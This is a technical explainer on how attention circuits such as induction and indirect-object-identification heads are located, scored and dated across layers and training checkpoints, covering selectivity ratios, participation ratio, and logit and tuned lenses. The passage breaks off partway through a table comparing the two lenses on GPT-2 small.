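# Tracing how an attention circuit forms across a transformer's layers and over training

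## What is an attention circuit, and what counts as its formation?

An attention circuit is a set of attention heads in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The heads are usually in different layers, and together they carry out one computation, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Each head is a unit in a transformer layer that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a network computes from its weights and internal activity, ask which layers a circuit operates in and when it forms during training.

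*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's computation as a graph, with components such as heads as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. A circuit is a subgraph whose parts jointly produce some behaviour. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) also require the subgraph to be the smallest one that is faithful, meaning that the model still behaves the same way on the task when everything outside the subgraph is corrupted. In practice, they accepted subgraphs that recover at least 80 percent of the model's performance, so what counts as the circuit for a task depends partly on the chosen cut-off.

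### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means that token is more likely to come next. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, the model gives it about 2.7 times the probability.

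Between input and output, each position carries a long vector that researchers call the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

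Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into logits.

Most methods for locating a circuit rely on this sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, where whatever a layer writes stays until a later layer removes it. A head in layer 20 can therefore read what a head in layer 3 wrote, even if the layers in between did nothing with it. Each head reads and writes only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so the stream can carry many such messages at once.

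### The two parts of an attention head

Elhage and colleagues split a head into two parts. The query-key part sets where the head reads from. It computes a query vector at the current position $i$ and a key vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and it gives most attention to the positions whose keys match the query best. The value-output part sets what the head writes once the attention is fixed. With $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$:

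$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are the head's attention pattern. For each $i$ they add up to 1, so a head must always attend to some token. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token when they have no better match, a behavior called attention sink.

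A head's attention depends on one pair of tokens and its written output on another, and no part of the head combines all three tokens. Elhage and colleagues found single heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Because of the split, such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". More importantly for studying circuits, a head can attend to the right token and still write something useless or harmful.

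A head can also build on the output of heads in earlier layers. It reads the residual stream through three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and an earlier head can change what any of them reads. Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. A change to the queries or keys affects where the later head attends, while a change to the values alone affects what information it moves.

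### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

The standard example of composition is the induction circuit, which completes the pattern "A B … A" with B. For example, if "Vernon Dursley" appears early in a text and "Vernon" appears again later, the circuit predicts "Dursley" next, assuming each name is one token.

In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Dursley" attends one place back, to "Vernon", and writes information about that token into the stream. The stream at "Dursley" now encodes both "Dursley" and the preceding "Vernon". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Vernon" forms a query from that token. Its keys use the information about the preceding token, so the query best matches the key at "Dursley". The head attends there, and its value-output part copies the information about "Dursley", which raises the logit for that token. This is called K-composition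 because the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's keys, in effect shifting them by one place.

The circuit needs two attention layers because all heads in a layer work in parallel from the same input. In the first layer, the stream at "Dursley" contains "Dursley" and perhaps its position, but no information yet about earlier tokens. A first-layer head at the second "Vernon" can easily attend to the first "Vernon", but it can copy only "Vernon" from there. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models do copy tokens, but only where the copied token is a plausible continuation based on general statistics. An induction circuit works even on random tokens that never follow each other in ordinary text.

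*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that, for inputs of length $n$, a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can solve the task only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. Two layers can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows only with $\log n$. The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob holds a position in it. For Bob always to recover the bit at his position, Alice must send at least $k$ bits. The proof interleaves Alice's bits with markers that Bob places, so that the correct induction answer at the last token is the bit Bob wants. A single layer of attention only takes weighted averages over positions, so Alice can summarise her share of them in a message of order $hmp$ bits.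 If the model solves the task, this message lets Bob recover his bit, so it must be at least $k$ bits long.

Despite the paper's title, the theorem does not rule out an induction head in a one-layer model of ordinary size. One layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers gives a product of about 147,000, far above a context of 2,048 tokens. Elhage and colleagues found empirically that induction heads do not appear in one-layer models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found the same in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

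Olsson and colleagues also changed what "induction head" means in practice. Tracing the weights is possible in a two-layer toy model but very hard in a large model with multilayer perceptrons. They therefore call any head an induction head if it raises the likelihood of B after "A B … A" on repeated sequences of random tokens. Because this definition covers only the head's behavior, the previous-token head behind it is only inferred until someone tests for it.

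### Naming the right person

Induction is close to pure copying, whereas indirect object identification (IOI), the other task often studied in this field, requires a model to choose between two names. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Interpretability in the Wild* with unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". One way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the remaining one.

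The usual notation marks four positions. IO is the indirect object, "Mary". S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, "John". END is the last token, here "to", where the model must produce its answer. The score is the logit difference at END:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \ell(\text{IO}) - \ell(\text{S})$$

Wang and colleagues analyzed GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Its mean logit difference is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and it prefers that name in 99.3 percent of prompts. They attributed most of this performance to a circuit of 26 heads.

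A logit difference compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which matters a good deal early in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) measured a small model, Pythia 160M, at a point where it clearly favoured the repeated name, which was wrong, over the correct one. Their mean probabilities were only 2.4 percent and 1.2 percent, so the model was unlikely to give either answer.

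### Depth, training and three meanings of "formed"

"Early" and "late" are ambiguous when describing a circuit, because they can refer to depth or to training. Depth is the order of computation within one forward pass, the single run through the layers that yields a prediction. The weights stay fixed during this run, and the previous-token head has to act before the induction head because it sits in an earlier layer. Training is the order of learning, over many thousands of updates to the weights. A head's place in one order does not determine its place in the other. For example, a head in layer 2 may take on its role long after a head in layer 9 does. Researchers can study depth in a single finished model, and most circuit work has looked only at the end of pre-training, as Tigges and colleagues point out. To study formation, they need several saved states of the same model from different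 points in training.

Researchers also need to specify which change they are dating. The claim that a circuit had formed by step 2,000 may mean that the attention pattern was present, for example that a previous-token head attended one place back. It may mean that the head had a causal effect, so that ablating it (removing its output or replacing it with an average) changed the model's answer. Or it may mean that the model could do the task, such as continuing the sequence or naming the right person, by any mechanism.

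A head's attention pattern and its effect on the output sometimes develop together. Dahiya and Blondin followed a head that, in the fully trained Pythia 160M, lowers the logit of the repeated name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. While the model still preferred the wrong name, this head gave less than one percent of its attention to the repeated mention and had almost no direct effect on that name's logit. Both the attention and the effect grew over the same interval in which the model began to answer correctly.

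A head's attention pattern and its function can also appear at different times, in either order. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports previous-token heads in Pythia that had the right attention pattern at step 512 but no measurable function yet. In OLMo, another open model, heads that end up attending to the first token already mattered at step 1,000, before that pattern had appeared. A difference in measurement sensitivity seems unlikely to explain both results, because the less sensitive measurement should lag each time. The OLMo result needs some caution, though, because the study chose its heads by their role at the end of training, and at step 1,000 the same heads may have mattered for some other job.

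A head can have a fully formed attention pattern and still lower the correct token's score. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) examined the ten heads that attend most strongly to the token after an earlier match. In an ordinarily trained model, two of them lowered the correct token's score, and in a variant whose training discouraged copying, six of the ten did. Redundancy could also make ablation results misleading. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) raises the possibility that several heads learn to copy and persist as backups for one another. Removing one of them would then change little, even if that head was working.

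### Where the saved models come from

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Few developers publish their checkpoints, so much of the evidence on how circuits form comes from a few open suites, especially Pythia. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) covers eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order, and a second set trained on a deduplicated copy of the data. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained state, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every 1,000 steps to step 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion. Researchers can also reconstruct exactly which text a model had seen by any step.

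In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released all intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training for the latest OLMo models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. OLMoE, by Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters on each token. It has checkpoints every 5,000 steps.

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a circuit's formation. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads appear after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, a range in which Pythia has only two checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000. OLMoE trains on about 4.2 million tokens per step, based on the token counts in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), so its checkpoint at step 5,000 comes about 21 billion tokens into training. If its induction heads formed on the usual schedule, they formed well before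 that checkpoint. To study IOI more closely, Dahiya and Blondin used a separately trained copy of Pythia 160M with a checkpoint every 50 steps around the period of interest. Accuracy reached its low point at step 2,850 in that copy, compared with step 2,000 in the official model.

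## How is an attention pattern scored, head by head?

On a 256-token prompt, a single attention head produces about 33,000 attention weights, one for each pair of positions it can connect. Pythia 1B, the Pythia model with one billion parameters, has 128 heads, and nobody can inspect all their maps by eye at every checkpoint. Researchers instead pick out the entries where a given kind of head should put its attention, and average them:

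$$s = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\;\sum_{j \in T(i)} A_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, $Q$ is the set of positions where attention is measured, and $T(i)$ is the set of target positions for $i$. The score is the share of attention on the target positions, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Scoring each head at each checkpoint gives a grid, with layers along one side and training along the other. Olsson and colleagues scored the heads of twelve small models at 200 checkpoints each, and those of six larger models at 14 or 15 each. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked attention to the first token across the layers and checkpoints of two models with the Pythia 410M design. This attention rose sharply in the middle and late layers of the ordinary model, but stayed much lower throughout training in the other model, which had an extra gate after the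 attention step.

Tigges and colleagues reduced the grid to a single curve by adding up the scores of all heads in a task's circuit at each checkpoint. The curve shows when a pattern grows, but not which layer it is in or whether the same heads produce it from one checkpoint to the next.

### The standard scores

Take four unrelated tokens and repeat them once: "lamp river seven oak lamp river seven oak". At the second "river", in position 6, a head can attend to six positions. Suppose its weights on them, from first to last, are 0.20, 0.05, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Each score reads a different entry from this row:

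| Score | Target from the second "river" | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | "seven" in position 3, which followed the first "river" | 0.60 |
| Duplicate token | the first "river", in position 2 | 0.05 |
| Previous token | the second "lamp", in position 5 | 0.05 |
| First token | the first "lamp", in position 1 | 0.20 |

At this position the head behaves like an induction head. Olsson and colleagues compute its prefix-matching score by averaging over a longer test of 25 random tokens, repeated four times after a start-of-sequence token. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses 50 tokens, also repeated four times. It found that about 3 percent of heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, score 0.3 or more, and the best reach 0.98. By the fourth repeat a token has three earlier copies, and the head may divide its attention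 among the tokens that followed them. The formula above adds these shares. Averaging the individual shares instead would cap the score at about 0.5, so the published values probably come from adding.

The tokens are random because, in ordinary text, a head can attend to the right place for other reasons. After "Vernon", a head that attends to likely next tokens may attend to the earlier "Dursley" regardless of what preceded it. Olsson and colleagues used random tokens to exclude such heads. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also uses them to keep the statistics of normal text from affecting the measurement. The previous-token score depends only on position, and Olsson and colleagues compute it on ordinary training text.

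The copying score measures what a head writes, whereas the other four scores describe where it reads. Olsson and colleagues run the head on 25 random tokens and pass its output directly through the model's output matrix, which shows the logits it would raise if no later layer intervened. They subtract the mean logit, set negative values to zero, and compute how much of the remaining increase goes to the attended token rather than to the other tokens in the sample. After rescaling, a score of 1 means the head raises only the attended token's logit, and −1 means it raises only the logits of the other tokens.

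A second version of the copying score needs no prompts. It takes the matrix that maps an attended token to its effect on the logits and divides the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. If tokens tend to raise their own logits, the eigenvalues are mostly positive and the result is close to 1. Olsson and colleagues compared the two versions in small models without multilayer perceptrons and found that they agreed well.

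### When a head counts as an attention sink

Before anyone can count attention sinks, they have to decide how much attention to the first token is enough. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) averages each head's attention to the first token and reports the share of heads above a cutoff $\epsilon$:

$$\text{Sink}(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \alpha > \epsilon}{L \times H}$$

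Here $\alpha$ is a head's average attention to the first token, and the model has $L$ layers of $H$ heads each. According to the paper, there is no principled way to choose $\epsilon$. The paper also fixes the prompt length, for instance at 64 tokens, because the result depends on it.

A fixed cutoff works badly for heads that are still changing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared checkpoints from before and after a model gained an ability, and first tried to exclude sinks by checking whether the first token received the most attention from every position. That test missed heads that were still becoming sinks. The paper therefore tested instead whether attention from every position to the first token had grown between the two checkpoints. This second test needs both checkpoints, so it doesn't work on a single saved model.

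### The selectivity ratio

A raw attention score of 0.10 is below the even share of 0.17 on a six-token prompt, but about 25 times the even share on a 256-token prompt. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) corrects for prompt length by dividing the attention on the target by a "uniform-other baseline", and calls the result selectivity.

The exact form of that baseline takes some working out. The companion paper that defines the method, Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, prints it as $1/(T-k)$ for $T$ tokens and $k$ targets. With 256 tokens and one target, the ratio could then never exceed 255, even for a head that attended to nothing else. Yet the same paper reports ratios of 681, 27,776 and nearly 100 million. These must have a different denominator, almost certainly the attention measured on other positions, which the paper does tabulate for one small model. If the baseline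 is the average over all the other positions, a head that puts a share $a$ of its attention on one target among $n$ visible positions has

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{(1-a)/(n-1)} = (n-1)\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

In the "river" example, the other five positions share 0.40, or 0.08 each, so the induction selectivity is 0.60 / 0.08 = 7.5. The ratio grows with the length of the prompt even if the head keeps exactly the same share on its target:

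| Visible positions | Selectivity at a 60% share | Share needed for a selectivity of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 91% |
| 64 | 95 | 44% |
| 256 | 383 | 16% |
| 2,048 | 3,071 | 2.4% |

A cutoff of 50 is therefore very strict on a short prompt and lax on a long one, so selectivities can't be compared across prompt lengths. Xu uses 256-token prompts in all the induction tests, so the selectivities from those tests can be compared with each other.

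The ratio also exaggerates differences between heads that are already close to perfect. The sharpest previous-token head in Pythia 160M has a selectivity of 81,792, and the one in Pythia 410M has 23,634. By the formula above, both put about 99 percent or slightly more of their attention on the previous token. I would not infer a threefold difference in function from these scores, and the raw share is more useful for such heads.

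Early in training, the ratio can fail numerically. Xu had to use 32-bit arithmetic for the early checkpoints of Pythia 1B because some ratios were undefined in 16-bit arithmetic. Xu attributes this to the baseline attention falling below the smallest positive number the format can hold. This is a little puzzling, since attention spread evenly over 256 tokens is about 0.004 and the 16-bit limit is near 0.00000006. Whatever the cause, an undefined ratio at a near-random checkpoint is an arithmetic error, not evidence about the head.

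### Choosing a threshold

Xu labels a head with its strongest pattern if the selectivity for that pattern exceeds 30. A head needs 50 to count as part of the induction circuit and 100 to count as part of the previous-token circuit, because previous-token ratios are much higher. The cutoff of 50 came from Pythia 410M, where removing all eleven heads above it reduced accuracy on the induction test from 3.7 percent to zero. It also worked fairly well for three larger models. In Pythia 1B, however, heads between 10 and 50 also contributed, so the apparent size of the circuit depends on the cutoff.

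A separate question is what selectivity a head would reach by chance. To find out, Xu replaced the true induction target with a randomly chosen position and computed the same ratio, 500 times per checkpoint. Xu did this at five checkpoints of Pythia 1B:

| Training step | 99th percentile, random targets | Maximum, random targets | Maximum, true target | Heads above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
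| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7 | 125 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256 | 178 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74 | 192 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 768 | 152 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482 | 182 | 33 |

The 99th percentile hardly moves because most heads give an arbitrary position about as much attention as any other. The maximum depends on rare cases in which a head concentrates its attention on one position and the random draw happens to pick it. By the formula above, a selectivity of 768 corresponds to a head with about 75 percent of its attention on the drawn position. At three of the five checkpoints, the highest random score exceeded the score of the best real induction head, so a cutoff based on the maximum would have excluded every induction head in the model.

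Because the percentile is stable, the same cutoff can be used for this whole stretch of training. But a cutoff of 2 is low. On 256 tokens, a selectivity of 2 is less than 1 percent of a head's attention, and Xu uses it only to narrow down which heads to examine. The check also starts at step 1,000, so it doesn't show how the noise behaves in the near-random models before that.

### An early sign that a head is specializing

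Pattern scores need a pattern to look for. The participation ratio does not, and it uses what the head writes rather than where it attends. Xu runs a head on 2,000 prompts, collects its output vector at the same point in each, and stacks the vectors into a matrix. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this matrix measure how much the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From them Xu computes

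$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The result is roughly the number of directions the outputs use. It is 1 if every prompt produces the same vector up to scale, and 20 if the outputs spread equally over 20 directions. Three directions with shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter give about 2.8.

Xu tested the measure on a small 51-million-parameter model that learned to recall a secret code word from earlier in a children's story. At step 400, when the model recalled 5 percent of the code words, four heads in the first layer had ratios of about 2. Each head's output was nearly the same whatever the code word was. By step 1,000, the model recalled 92 percent and the four ratios were above 20. In a later checkpoint, these heads gave the code word 42 to 95 times as much attention as other positions, while the other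 heads in the layer gave it at most 18 times as much.

In larger models, the participation ratio can rise before the attention pattern appears. In the strongest induction head of Pythia 1B, in layer 4, Xu found that the participation ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. The head's induction selectivity was still 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens and reached 172 by 6.3 billion. Xu estimates that the pattern took about twelve times as many tokens to appear as the rise in participation ratio, but there is no measurement between 1.07 and 6.3 billion. The pattern may have formed soon after 1.07 billion tokens, in which case it took only about twice as many.

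The same head shows why a high participation ratio does not reveal what a head specializes in. At 0.54 billion tokens, when the ratio had just jumped, the head's induction selectivity was 0.2, so it gave the induction target less attention than an average position. It was responding to the content of the prompt in some other way. Any head whose output varies with the text will score high, even an untrained one. In untrained Pythia models, first-layer heads start near 60 because they average over nearly all positions and every random prompt has a different average. Their ratios then fall during training. Xu therefore ranks heads by how long they keep a high ratio over the whole run and uses pattern scores to find out what they do.

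### Heads that the scores misdescribe

Labelling each head with its strongest pattern works poorly in a model full of sinks. By the end of training, the first token is the strongest pattern for 58 percent of heads in Pythia 1B and 81 percent in OLMo 1B. One head in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, which by the formula above means that about 53 percent of its attention goes to the first token and 33 percent to the induction target. This head is labelled a sink, yet removing it alone cut induction accuracy in half. Xu found one head with the induction label among the 80 that ranked highest by participation ratio in this model, but found eleven induction heads when checking all 384 for induction alone.

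Induction heads are defined by prefix matching and copying, but a head can score high on one and low on the other. Olsson and colleagues describe an induction head in a 13-billion-parameter model that copies text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head, in layer 7 of the model's 40 layers, helps to translate between English, French and German. Its prefix-matching score is higher, at 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process this head's output further before it affects the prediction. The copying score measures only the direct route to the logits, so it would not capture such an effect.

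*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* argues that prefix matching alone is enough to identify induction heads, since many irrelevant heads also copy. Prefix matching is a reasonable way to list candidates, but it is a less reliable guide to what a head does, because some of the strongly matching heads described earlier lower the correct token's score.

Scores based on literal token matching miss other heads. Using *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It works like an induction head but matches rhymes instead of identical tokens. Another head in the same model has three unrelated jobs, so a score built for one of them would miss the other two. This head joins the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and links one line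 break to the previous one.

### From pattern to function

The most direct evidence that a head's attention pattern may not reveal its function comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming the person mentioned once. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for heads that attend more to the correct name than to the repeated one. The most selective head in Pythia 1B attends to the correct name about 20 times as much. Removing the top five heads should lower accuracy if they supply the answer, but it raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so the increase may be noise, but accuracy certainly did not drop. In OLMoE, removing heads chosen in the same way lowered accuracy by 18 points.

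Xu calls the Pythia heads correlates of the task, which read an answer that earlier layers have already computed. I think this goes slightly too far. Removing five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered performance by 33 points, and removing both groups lowered it by 53, so the heads Xu calls correlates seem to contribute something when the other five are missing.

Searching for the induction pattern can also miss a head that affects induction. One OLMoE head attends to earlier copies of the current token, and its induction selectivity never exceeds 1, so the search would not have listed it. Yet Xu found that removing this head lowered accuracy on the induction test by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

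Researchers argued over the same gap before anyone studied it in circuits. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. They could also find very different attention weights that gave equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the reason for the prediction.

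Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how one defines the term, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They succeeded in training models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, but those weights performed poorly in a simple diagnostic model. The attention a model learns normally thus seems to hold useful information, even if other weights could produce the same answers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate proved neither side right.

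It is unclear how much of this carries over to transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A transformer has hundreds of heads, and after the first layer, the vector at each position also holds information from other positions. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The attention pattern accurately showed where the head attended, but not what information it read there.

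## At which layer can the answer be read, and which heads write it?

Two methods measure how much a head's output moves the model toward the right answer, and both rely on the residual stream being a sum. The logit lens takes the sum partway through the layers and converts it into logits, as if the model ended there. Direct logit attribution splits the full sum into terms, one for each head or layer.

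### Splitting the logits into a sum

Before the final stream $h_L$ reaches the output matrix $W_U$, the model normalizes it. The usual step, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. The logit lens applies the same steps to the stream after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

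Normalization complicates direct logit attribution. The mean, gain and offset cause little trouble, because neighboring weights can absorb them, as *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) explains. The division by $\sigma$ is harder, since $\sigma$ depends on the output of every component at once. The common solution, which *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes, is to freeze $\sigma$ at the value it took on that prompt. The logits stay the same, and they become a plain sum. For the logit difference between a correct token $a$ and a wrong token $b$:

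$$\mathrm{LD} = c + \sum_k \frac{d \cdot o_k}{\sigma_L}$$

Here $o_k$ is the vector that component $k$ wrote into the stream at the last position, counting the embedding as a component. The direction $d$ is the output matrix's row for $a$ minus its row for $b$, adjusted for the gain and the mean, and the constant $c$ comes from the offset. Each term is one component's direct logit attribution. For an attention layer, $o_k$ is the layer's output, and for a head it is the head's share of that output. The heads' terms add up to the layer's term, apart from a bias that some models include.

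Probabilities do not split this way, because each one depends on the logits of all the other tokens. For this reason, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used the logit difference to measure each component's contribution, and used probabilities only to measure how far the model's final answer had moved.

### One prediction, read both ways

Suppose a model prefers "Mary" to "John" with a final logit difference of 3.0. Head A contributes +2.4, head B in a later layer contributes +1.1, and a third head in a still later layer contributes −0.9. Everything else totals +0.4, and for simplicity all of it comes before head A, with $c$ equal to zero.

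| Component | Direct logit attribution | Logit lens afterward | Odds for "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | +0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Head A | +2.4 | 2.8 | 16 to 1 |
| Head B | +1.1 | 3.9 | 49 to 1 |
| Later head | −0.9 | 3.0 | 20 to 1 |

The lens column is the running total of the attribution column. It shows how the preference builds up with depth, but each step gives only the total for a layer. If head A's layer had two more heads, contributing +2.0 and −2.0, the lens readings would be the same.

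The layer at which the answer can be read depends on the criterion used. In the lens readout, "Mary" is ahead from the start, but its margin becomes large only after head A and peaks before the last head acts.

The running total is exact only if every reading uses the final $\sigma_L$, but the actual lens divides each reading by the standard deviation at that layer. If the stream after head A had half the final standard deviation, the lens would show 5.6 there instead of 2.8. The sign would not change, but the difference between two lens readings would no longer equal what the layer in between contributed.

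A head can also make a positive contribution in two ways, by raising the logit for "Mary" or by lowering the logit for "John". The head that Dahiya and Blondin followed in Pythia 160M lowered the logit for the repeated name. Attributing each name's logit separately distinguishes the two cases.

Late components that lower the right answer's score, like the last head in the table, also occur in real models. Datta and colleagues asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The models did about as well as random guessing among three answers. Yet early and middle layers contained information about the right count, and a few late components, mostly the last two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), suppressed the right answer. The lens alone would be weak evidence for this, because a layer that always favors "1" is right on a third of the prompts.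 Datta and colleagues also trained classifiers on the internal vectors and replaced activations to see which components changed the answer.

Whether a layer appears to suppress the correct answer can depend on the measure. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the final MLP of GPT-2 small at the 38 percent of positions where seven particular neurons were all active. The MLP lowered the probability of the correct next token at these positions by 2 percentage points on average. But it moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, so accuracy rose.

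### Reading a model layer by layer

The 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, by nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, readings from early layers were often nonsense or shallow guesses, and later readings moved smoothly toward the final prediction. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", readings from the middle layers favored completing the last word as "autoreceptor", and readings from later layers favored "autoregressive".

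A model could rotate the stream at every layer and undo the rotation at the end, which would make the stream unreadable through the output matrix in the middle layers without changing the predictions. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so directions tend to keep their meaning. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favors many small changes over a few large ones.

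One test in the post involved copying from a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked that word near the top only in the last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word kept an unusually high rank through many layers. The information was therefore available there many layers before it reached the position where the model had to predict the word, as one would expect if an attention head fetched it late. The lens reads one position at a time, so it shows when the word arrives but not which head moved it.

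### The tuned lens

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found no sensible predictions before layer 21 in one example from GPT-Neo 2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens was also biased toward some tokens regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average distribution over the vocabulary differed from the model's average output distribution by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

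Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to an assumption in the method. Stopping at layer $\ell$ amounts to setting everything the later layers would add to zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, the output matrix expects that vector and the lens leaves it out. Directions in the stream may also change their meaning gradually with depth. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

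$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's own output, including its mistakes, the lens cannot reduce its training loss by learning correct answers that the model does not give.

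A learned map could still pick up patterns that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased each one in the model itself. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. This is evidence that the tuned lens shows what later layers can use, but not that it shows what an earlier layer has finished computing.

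### How far the lenses disagree

Balogh ran both lenses on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, over 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows how often each lens ranked the correct next token first.

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 7.6 |
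| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
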